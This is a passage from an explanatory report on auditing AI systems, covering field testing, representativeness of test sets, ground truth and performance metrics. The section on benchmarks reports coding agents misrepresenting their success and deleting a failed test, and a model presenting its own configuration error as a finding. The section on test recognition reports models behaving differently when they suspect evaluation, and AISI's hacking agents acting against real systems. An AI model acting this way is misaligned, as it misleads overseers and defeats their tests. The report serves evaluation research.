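| Scenario | Volunteers use a complete system in a simulated setting | The setting, the instructions and the choice of volunteers | Real motives, crowds, weather and working pressure |
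| Operational | The system's actual users meet it in its actual place of use | Very little | Exact repetition and, usually, ground truth |

Vendors of face recognition like to cite NIST results, which come from technology tests. Resaro, a company that tests AI products, gives two reasons why these results may not apply to a particular buyer. Standard benchmarks assume powerful servers, while some buyers need software that runs on a small device near the camera. And some vendors do not sell the algorithm they submitted to NIST.

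Resaro therefore built its own test for a buyer of such devices. It created images that imitated the buyer's conditions, measured the demands on the hardware and examined presentation attacks, in which someone tries to fool the camera with, say, a photograph or a mask. Some products gave up accuracy for speed, and results varied with image quality and the size of the face in the picture. Resaro's public summary contains no error rates, so other buyers can copy the method but not use the results. Resaro also warns that a major upgrade could make the evaluation out of date.

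An operational test includes conditions that Resaro could only imitate, but the tester usually doesn't know who each person is. ISO/IEC therefore use the *system rejection rate*, the share of all attempts in which the system does not recognise the person. This differs from the *false reject rate*, the share of genuine attempts that the system wrongly rejects.

Suppose an automatic passport gate turns away 600 of 10,000 travellers, a system rejection rate of 6%. If 100 of the travellers were impostors and the gate stopped 90 of them, it wrongly rejected 510 of the 9,900 honest travellers, or 5.2%. Suppose also that 300 of those 510 had looked away from the camera or kept a hat on. Laboratory testers often exclude such attempts, which would leave 210 rejections among 9,600 travellers, or 2.2%. A vendor would probably prefer to advertise the 2.2% figure, but the airport needs the 6% figure to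 plan staffing.

To get from the first figure to the second, the tester needs extra evidence, such as having an officer check everyone the gate rejects and a sample of those it accepts. Live trials of police cameras have a similar difficulty, since nobody knows the identity of every passer-by. Testers can also misread logs, because a count of rejections does not distinguish a failed match from a jammed gate, and match scores do not show that someone stored a passport photograph incorrectly.

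People's familiarity with a device also affects the results. Frequent users tend to get fewer false rejections and pass through faster, so tests on office workers who use a gate every day are a poor guide to how it will perform with travellers who use one twice a year. To predict the long-term performance of a newly installed device, ISO/IEC advise testers to let people get used to it before collecting data. Testers could wait two weeks, for example, or until the learning curve flattens.

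The test itself can change the conditions. If the gate takes longer because it is saving every image, people may behave differently in front of it. Bringing in an air conditioner on a hot day, or collecting no data that day, also changes what the test measures, and the standard requires testers to document this. Testers should leave the threshold and the number of permitted attempts at their normal settings, because both affect how people learn to use the device.

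Even a faithful operational test may not include the condition that worries the auditor. A test during a cloudy month provides no evidence about direct sunlight on the camera, and if the sunny days coincide with the holiday crowds, the tester can't separate the two effects. The standard therefore gives technology and scenario tests a role even for systems already in use, because a tester can point a lamp at the camera and change nothing else. ISO marked the standard for revision in 2026, but using operational and controlled tests together in this way would suit most AI systems.

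### Benchmarks and real work

Most benchmarks for general-purpose language models resemble technology tests, with fixed questions and answers that are easy to grade. In the field, a model used for work may have to find missing information, use unfamiliar tools and follow an unwritten house style.

Epoch AI, a research group that maintains an index of models' benchmark results, tested models on the work of its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, which they graded by the standards they apply to colleagues. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements.

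Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, did not tie. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, although the two were nearly level on Epoch's benchmark index. A company choosing between the top two by the index alone would have had no reason to expect such a difference. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

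The gap may differ elsewhere. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a single task can move a model's average by up to nine points, so two tasks could account for a 17-point gap. Epoch's staff also chose the tasks and set the standard, which makes the result more useful to Epoch than to a law firm, which would have to repeat the exercise with its own work.

Individual mistakes are easier to learn from than averages. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark question with one checkable answer would be unlikely to expose this kind of error. By contrast, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step.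 An average of 65% can hide both kinds of result. Hong and colleagues point out that a person who submitted any of the remaining tasks at that standard would have had to revise it.

Epoch's test is closest to a scenario test, since the tasks were realistic but the models did them for an evaluation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined records of ordinary work, from 8,600 sessions in which people had used AI agents to write software. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it had failed to convert. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the agents used at Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so another company's rate could be quite different.

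### Systems that can recognise a test

A language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, unlike a passport gate, which works the same way whether or not an auditor is present. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

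This weakens the inference from test to field. Let *t* be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, *r*₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and *r*₀ its rate in the rest. Then:

observed rate = *t r*₁ + (1 − *t*)*r*₀

If the model usually takes its work in the field to be real, *r*₀ is the rate that matters there. With *t* at 96%, only about 20 of 500 test cases would provide direct evidence about *r*₀. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, *r*₀ could be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Those 20 cases may also be unusual, since the model did not suspect they were tests.

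None of this matters if *r*₁ and *r*₀ are equal. A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. The evidence so far is that suspicion can change a model's behavior, but not always in the same direction.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This suggests the models were partly responding to guesses about what the tester wanted.

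Others have found that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being evaluated. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, presented as tentative, using a task that tempted models to cheat. When the task included an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

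An auditor therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a few points to a test result. The size and direction of the effect have to be measured for each model, for example by running the same cases with and without signs of a test. Developers don't always report the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives figures for how often the model recognises tests but includes little about how this changes its behaviour.

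Testers can also make a test harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper published by OpenAI, describes a method in which testers remove identifying details from real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model continue them. This makes the requests as varied as those in real use, but people made them to the earlier model and may ask different things of a better one.

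### Cost, risk and staged trials

Field tests are expensive and can't be repeated under exactly the same conditions. They can also be dangerous. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of AI agents, it gave them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it could resume most of its evaluation work, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test designs.

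These are good reasons not to begin with a field test, but without one, failures may go uncounted once the system is in use. The usual solution is a staged trial, which adds more of the field conditions only after the system has passed under easier ones.

A hospital could start by running new software on recorded scans from its own machines. It could then connect the software to live scans while hiding the output from staff (shadow mode). This tests the scanners, the connected software, the network and the load on the computers without affecting any patient's treatment. It doesn't test how radiologists respond to alerts, so the next stage would be to use the software in one department, where staff could switch it off. If a problem appears only at that last stage, the hospital has a good idea of where to look for the cause.

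An operator can also go back a stage when a problem appears. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo kept operating. A temporary pause during those hours would have limited the cars to conditions they could handle while the company checked its fix, though it would have made the taxi service worse for a few hours a day.

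The time and money needed for a field test depend on what the auditor wants to know. A day's visit to a few clinics with a camera and a stopwatch would have revealed much of the trouble in Thailand. At a rejection rate of 21%, 50 photographs would have produced about ten rejections. Measuring whether the software prevented blindness would take years. Quick, inexpensive checks of the conditions should come first, because there is little point in running an expensive trial of software that can't read the clinic's photographs.

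The lack of exact repetition is harder to solve. An auditor can record the light, the workload and the software version, then compare results from similar conditions on the next visit. The auditor can also use stored inputs to rerun the software exactly, but cannot reproduce how the people around it behaved. Beyond that, auditors have little settled practice to follow, and Rao and colleagues report repeated calls from practitioners for guidance on methods such as field studies.

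Staged trials are least useful for rare and dangerous situations, because even a long trial may contain very few of them. A scenario test is safer and faster for these. A company can park a school bus on a closed track, switch on its lights and send a car past it 300 times in different weather and from different angles. The company still has to check that its cars stop for school buses on real streets.

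## Whether the test data represent the cases the system handles

A company that sends a car past a parked school bus 300 times learns a lot about how the car handles school buses, but almost nothing about how often it makes mistakes on an ordinary day. To learn about that, the company could test the car on 300 journeys picked at random from its logs, though these would show almost nothing about how it handles school buses. Either set of tests might be called representative, so an auditor should ask which cases the tests are meant to represent.

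People have argued for more than a century over what "representative" means. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) describe how the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer told the International Statistical Institute in 1895 that a sample could stand in for a full count. Some members thought the idea dangerous. Kiaer hoped for an "approximate miniature" of the population, but Chasalow and Levy point out that no sample can match its population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics.

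Three narrower meanings of "representative" matter for audits. A test set can *match the mix* of cases in use, so that if a fifth of a hospital's patients are children, a fifth of the test cases involve children. It can *cover every group*, with enough cases from each to measure how well the system does on it. Or it can *include rare dangerous cases*. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examined how 140 papers presenting new datasets at two AI conferences used the idea of representativeness. Of these, 93 relied on coverage and only 25 on matching a population, while 12 called their data representative without giving a reason.

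When the number of test cases is limited, matching the mix of cases seen in practice can conflict with including enough of each kind. Suppose a hospital can check 1,000 X-rays, and 80% of its patients are adults. A matching set has 800 adults and 200 children, while a set designed for coverage might have 500 of each. If a dangerous condition occurs in one patient in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 patients has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. The tester could include 50 cases from an archive, but they would make up 5% of the test, 500 times their share in practice.

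Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured a similar conflict in training data. They trained models to predict Californians' incomes, using either a sample that matched the state's mix of age, sex and race or one that favoured people with unusual characteristics. The second sample raised the average squared error by about 5% but cut a measure of the difference between predictions for white and Native American residents by about a third. Another method of favouring variety reduced accuracy by only 1% but narrowed the difference by only a tenth. The conflict is easier to manage with test data, because a tester can correct for the mix afterwards.

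### How the mix changes the overall error

A system's overall error is a weighted sum of its errors on each group. If *w* is a group's share of the cases and *e* the system's error rate on that group, then for *k* groups:

overall error = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*e*ₖ

Suppose the X-ray software is wrong about 2% of adults and 10% of children. If 80% of patients are adults and 20% are children, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the rate is 6%, though the system has not changed. A provider that wanted a better figure could test on 95% adults and report 2.4%, but a children's hospital using the software would see an error rate of about 10%.

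The remedy is to report the error rate for each group and let each deployer apply its own weights. Statisticians have accepted unequal sampling since the work of Jerzy Neyman in the 1930s, provided the sampler knows each case's chance of selection. Unequal sampling need not reduce precision much. With 1,000 X-rays, the standard error of the weighted overall error rate is about 0.6 percentage points whether the tester uses 800 from adults and 200 from children or 500 from each. For children alone, the equal split lowers the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.3.

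Weighting requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A hospital can get its patients' ages from its records, but a company that has just launched a chatbot doesn't yet know what people will ask it. Cases invented for a rare danger, such as the bus on the closed track, have no natural weight, so the tester should report them separately.

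Weights also correct only the mix, so if the children at one hospital are sicker than the children in the test, the 10% figure is wrong for them too. According to *Predictive Representativity* (2025), which concerns skin cancer detection, even a perfect sample of one population does not protect against this kind of domain shift. This is a practical worry in American medicine. A review that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite found that 71% of the studies that trained clinical models used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, while 34 states contributed no patients.

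A very large test set doesn't remove the problem. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, used 132,931 photographs of travellers leaving the United States to simulate boarding on 567 flights of 420 passengers each. With one stored photograph per passenger, the best algorithm failed to match only 0.13% of them. US law called for verification of 97% of travellers' exits, so the system in the airports might seem to pass easily. But Grother and colleagues say that their results don't answer that question, and list reasons why the figures could be off in either direction:

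- The airports' system could use passport and visa photographs, which are better than the arrivals-hall pictures in the test. Its real accuracy could therefore be higher.
- Airlines had sent some passengers to the paper queue, especially very tall or short people and those with children. The test's accuracy could be too high for this reason.
- NIST had prototypes from the developers and could not confirm that any airport used them.

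The test did reproduce one easily missed feature of real flights. People on a flight to Japan, for example, look more alike than a random set of travellers, which makes false matches more likely, so each simulated flight carried passengers from a single region.

### How many cases each group needs

Suppose the system makes no errors on *n* independent cases from a group. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, in samples of more than 30 patients.

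If a system makes no errors in 300 test cases, its true error rate could therefore be as high as about 1%, and if it makes none in 30, as high as about 10%. A single error in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to age and sex groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In AI testing, the rule matters most when applied to subgroups. Native Americans made up 0.9% of the Californians in the income data, so a test set of 3,000 people with the same mix would include about 27 of them. If the system made no errors, the auditor could conclude that its overall error rate was below 0.1%, but the rate for Native Americans could still be as high as about 11%. Including 300 Native Americans would take a test set of more than 33,000 people if it matched the population mix, but far fewer if the auditor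 selected them deliberately.

Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard divided people by three age bands, two sexes and nine racial categories, which makes 54 groups. At 300 cases each, that is 16,200 cases, or 2,700 hours of work for a specialist who needs ten minutes per case. An auditor therefore has to choose the groups that matter most, and should do so before seeing the results.

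A summary score for coverage doesn't show whether a group is large enough. One such score is Shannon entropy, −Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is each group's share of the sample, and it is highest when all groups are the same size. For the nine racial categories the maximum is 2.20. The matching sample scored 1.18, and the one favouring unusual people scored 1.82. But a sample of 18 people, two from each category, would get the maximum score and still be too small for an auditor to conclude anything from it.

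The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, which is an easy assumption to break. Three hundred photographs of 30 people may provide little more information than 30 independent cases. The rule also doesn't cover kinds of case that the tester left out. Adding more gradable photographs to Google's early Thai test would not have shown what happens with blurred ones. The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A limit of 11% for a small group mostly reflects how few people the tester included, so an auditor should report the rate as unknown and avoid suggesting that the system fails one person in nine.

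### Why correct answers are hard to get in use

Collecting cases from a working system is usually easy because the software logs them. Establishing the correct answer for each case, the ground truth, is harder. Rao and colleagues quote a paper by Dolin and colleagues that describes ground truth after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

An audit can overstate a system's accuracy if it takes place before the system's errors are discovered. When cancer-screening software flags a patient, a biopsy may confirm the cancer within weeks, but a cancer the software misses may go unnoticed until the patient has symptoms, perhaps two years later. An auditor who counts known cancers three months after the launch will find mostly those the software caught.

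The time experts need to check each case limits how many they can check. A radiologist can check a scan in minutes, but a lawyer may need an afternoon to judge whether a chatbot's legal advice was sound, and a second lawyer may disagree.

Sometimes the answer exists only for cases on which the system or its operator acted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this, with bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the record contains no outcomes for defendants the judge keeps in jail.

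Hiring works the same way. Suppose an employer uses software to rank 1,000 applicants, hires the top 200 and finds that 150 of them do well. The software's precision is 75%. Nobody knows how many of the other 800 would have done well, because the employer only has performance records for the people it hired. If 80 of them would have, the software found 150 of 230 good applicants, or 65%. If 400 would have, it found 150 of 550, or 27%.

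The software can also affect the records used to check it. If it warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and staff treat the patient in time, the record shows that the patient stayed well, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A doctor who sees the software's output before recording a diagnosis may be influenced by it, and an auditor who relies on that diagnosis is then partly comparing the software with itself.

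### Ways to get the answers, and their limits

The most dependable remedy is to have experts who can't see the system's output fully check a random sample of cases, including cases the system did not flag. This takes a lot of work at the outpatient clinic in the first section, where ten of the 100 bleeds were among the 9,415 scans that the software did not flag. But if the clinic checks only the alerts, it finds no missed bleeds and may conclude that sensitivity is 100%.

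Suppose the clinic also pays for checks on 500 randomly chosen unflagged scans. There is a 59% chance that none of them shows a bleed. If none does, then by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the unflagged scans, or about 56, could still be missed bleeds, and sensitivity could be anywhere between 62% and 100%. In the emergency department, where bleeds are ten times as common, checking 500 unflagged scans would find about six missed bleeds.

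The clinic can get a better estimate by checking more of the scans that scored just below the threshold. For example, it could check 400 of the 800 highest-scoring unflagged scans and 100 of the other 8,615. Each checked scan would then count as two in the first group and about 86 in the second. This is efficient if the software's scores are informative. If they aren't, the clinic may find a missed bleed among the low scores. That one bleed would add about 86 to the estimated total, and the clinic would have to decide whether the software has a serious fault or the sample was unlucky.

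Random checking is much harder when learning the outcome requires a risky action. An employer could hire a few rejected applicants at random, but a court can't release defendants it considers dangerous to see what they do. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, the defendants released by the most lenient judge include people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and an auditor can observe what they did. The auditor can then estimate how many defendants would have failed to return to court if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail from that larger group. The method provides no information on defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails.

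A deployer can also reserve data from its own setting. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a deployer using face recognition at a building's door takes images from the building's camera, labels each with the person's identity and compares the software's results with the labels. Ho and colleagues want vendors to provide tools for this. They advise deployers to hold back some test data and to set the required scores before the system goes live. Setting them later makes it tempting to accept whatever the system achieves. Reserved data become outdated, though, and staff photographs taken before a new camera was installed no longer represent the images the system receives.

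The easiest remedy is to compare the inputs a system receives with those in its tests, which does not require knowing the correct answers. One measure of the difference, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as those for the brightness of last year's images and this year's. Another, the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other if both are pictured as heaps of earth.

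Such comparisons show change but do not measure error. A fault that ruins 1% of images can't change the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by more than 0.01, which most people would ignore. The result also depends on what the auditor compares, since two sets of photographs can match in brightness but differ in colour.

The comparison also requires the vendor's data, which many vendors keep secret. As a compromise, Ho and colleagues suggest that the vendor publish a code computed from each of its images (a hash), which reveals nothing about the picture. The user then picks codes at random, and the vendor must show the matching images. This prevents the vendor from choosing a flattering sample, though it can't reveal images the vendor left off the list.

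### *Gender Shades* and the repeat audit

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known demonstration that the mix of people in a test set can hide errors. They tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Existing test sets contained few women with dark skin. IJB-A, a US government set, included 22 among its 500 people, or 4.4%. By the rule of three, software that made no errors on those 22 women could still have an error rate of about 13% on women with dark skin.

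Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a test set to cover men and women with both lighter and darker skin. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and classified each person's skin as lighter or darker on a scale that dermatologists use. About 21% were darker-skinned women. The software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but roughly 21–35% of darker-skinned women.

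Microsoft's software had an overall error of 6.3% on the new set. With IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error would have been about 2.2%, even if the error on each group had stayed the same.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*, using the same photographs. They ran it in August 2018, a little over a year after the original tests, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

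| Error rate | All faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 8.7% | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 6.6% | 22.5% |

All three audited companies had released new versions, and their errors on darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been audited before, had error rates close to those the audited companies had had a year earlier. This suggests the public audit caused at least part of the improvement, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017 and they may have improved as well. The audited companies also knew what the test looked like, so some of their gains may be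 specific to portraits of politicians.

Amazon objected that the second audit had used an out-of-date version of its software, and that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them. The objection about the task is fair, and an error rate for one shouldn't be quoted for the other. But error rates in face matching also differ between demographic groups. Ho and colleagues cite a NIST report in which false positive rates varied by factors of 10 to 100. In the later airport simulations, the most accurate algorithms missed so few people that differences in misses by race and sex hardly mattered, but false positives were still commonly two or three times as frequent for women as for men.

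Critics have also questioned whether skin colour caused the errors. Most of the darker-skinned people in the set were African and most of the lighter-skinned people Nordic, so the groups also differed in other facial features and in their photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru checked the South African politicians separately and found the same pattern, which makes the quality of the photographs an unlikely explanation. Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM altered skin tone in images and reported in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) that it did not drive the errors. They pointed instead to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to make-up. The cause matters to an engineer who wants to fix the software, but the test still showed that the software misclassified these women.

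Raji, Gebru and colleagues later warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that companies may improve only on the task and groups that an audit examines. A repeat audit should therefore keep some of the old cases for comparison and add new ones that the companies have not seen.

### Leaked and reused test sets

A test set leaks when its cases get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by recalling answers. This happens easily with language models, because developers train them on text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks.

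Leaked test questions can inflate a model's score. If a model can answer 70% of questions of a given type, but a fifth of the test questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

One way to look for a leak is to write new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse, but the strongest models of the time showed little sign of this.

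Developers can also make a test set unreliable without any leak, by repeatedly adjusting their models to raise their scores on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, using a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for years. They built a new test set by following the original procedure, and accuracy fell by 11–14%. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder and that years of reuse had done little damage. That is reassuring about reuse, but it is rather worrying that two test sets made to the same instructions gave such different figures.

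In hospitals, test data tend to leak into the training data in more mundane ways. One patient may have six scans, with four in the training data and two in the test data. The provider may also retrain its software on hospital records that the auditor had set aside for testing. To prevent such leaks, the auditor can split the data by patient rather than by scan, use only cases from after the model's last training date, and keep the test data off the provider's servers. The last step is difficult when the system runs only on those servers, because the provider receives every test case. The auditor then has to rely on a contract or use each case only once.

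Keeping a test set secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for wrong answers or missing groups. If the auditor published each old set when a new one replaced it, others could check the auditor's work, though only after the fact.

### Tests built from real traffic

Records of past conversations are the best evidence of what people ask a general-purpose language model, and developers and researchers have started to build tests from them. OpenAI, for example, tests a new model by having it continue old conversations. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 tasks selected from a collection of more than a million conversations between people and chatbots.

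These tests don't rely on invented questions, but their designers must still choose between kinds of representativeness. Lin and colleagues picked difficult tasks, which helps to separate good models from better ones. Most users ask for something easier, so a score on these tasks doesn't estimate how often a model fails its users. The people whose conversations were collected had also agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot, and they may differ from a bank's customers or a school's pupils. Rao and colleagues quote a similar warning that findings from Clio, Anthropic's tool for identifying patterns in conversations with its models, may not hold for other AI systems with other users.

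A deployer can make its test data more like the requests it receives by sampling its own logs. It first has to decide whether to sample messages or people. If 5% of users send half the messages, about half of a random sample of messages will come from those few people. Someone then has to write a correct answer for each request, or at least list what a good answer must contain. The deployer still has to add rare dangerous requests by hand.

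This requires people or software to read private conversations. Removing names is not enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found that tools for detecting personal information mostly miss sensitive material such as sexually explicit stories, and others who warn that the time and details of an event can identify a user. Apart from the legal requirements, many companies have promised their customers not to share such logs.

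Protecting users' privacy makes the test data less representative. If a company deletes every conversation about health, money or sex, it removes many of those in which a bad answer would do the most harm. If it asks for consent, it gets conversations only from people who don't mind having them read. An auditor also can't measure errors in answers to children or doctors without knowing which users they are. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted this information but had no good way to get it without identifying people.

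An auditor can work inside the deployer's systems and take away only aggregate figures, such as the number of errors per thousand requests on each subject. For small groups, which the auditor knows least about, even an aggregate figure can identify someone, so the deployer may refuse to release it.

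## Which performance metrics to use and what each leaves out

An error rate is the number of errors divided by a number of cases, so the same errors can look trivial or alarming depending on which cases the auditor divides by. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera and 20 of them are on a watchlist. The software recognises 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 6,000 of the others. It therefore raises 16 correct alerts and about 17 false ones, which means about half of its alerts are false.

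| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all passers-by classified correctly) | 99,979 / 100,000 | 99.98% |
| False positive rate | 17 / 99,980 | 0.017% |
| Sensitivity | 16 / 20 | 80% |
| Precision | 16 / 33 | 48% |

The software leaves alone more than 99.9% of the people who aren't on the list, but about half of its alerts are wrong, so the police and a critic could each cite a true figure to support their view. Someone about to walk past the camera will care most about the false positive rate, but an officer about to stop someone needs to know the precision.

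Accuracy is of little use when the people sought are this rare. If the police switched the camera off, they would miss all 20 people and flag nobody wrongly, making 20 errors instead of 21, so accuracy would go up.

The false positive rate in the table is also per passage, not per person. A commuter who passes the camera 450 times a year would have about a 7% chance of at least one false alert if passages were independent. In practice, the risk probably falls mostly on the few people who resemble someone on the list, and the software may flag them every week. An auditor can't distinguish these two situations from the rate per passage alone.

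As with the brain scans, precision depends on the base rate. If 200 of the passers-by were on the list, it would be about 90%. (The false positive rate would probably rise too, because the software would compare each passer-by with more faces.)

### The area under the curve

Sensitivity, precision and the false positive rate all depend on the threshold, so developers often report a metric that covers every threshold. They plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at each possible threshold and measure the area under the resulting receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half.

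Suppose a model gives scores of 9 and 4 to two patients who have an infection, and scores of 7, 3 and 2 to three patients who don't. Pairing each infected patient with each uninfected one makes six pairs. The infected patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect model would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

The Epic Sepsis Model is the most closely studied example of what this figure leaves out. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76–0.83 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic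 Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*).

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Patients developed sepsis in 843 of the stays with alerts, so its precision was 12%.

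Even that overstates what doctors gained, because all but 183 of those 843 patients had already received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to look into about 38 patients with alerts to find one whose treatment was late.

The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came partly from a disagreement about the right answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the researchers considered imprecise. Michigan was not an unusual case, though. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. (Two of the 11 were Michigan itself in overlapping periods.)

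An AUROC does not depend on the base rate or on any particular threshold, so a hospital can't use it to predict how many alerts to expect or how many will be right. It also depends only on the order of the scores. If Epic doubled every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a doctor who read the scores as percentages would be badly misled.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A warning about sepsis is worth much less once a doctor has started to treat it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital and scored the model on three sets of predictions. They took the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

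| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to the patient's discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so a precision of 5% is about what the hospital would get by picking patients at random. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and in 85% of the sepsis cases one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis early came from doctors who had already noticed it.

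Part of the fall occurs because less is known about a patient early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than that of Epic's model. The evaluation may also be somewhat harsh, because a lactate test was the first order in nearly half of the cases that had one, and a doctor can order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis.

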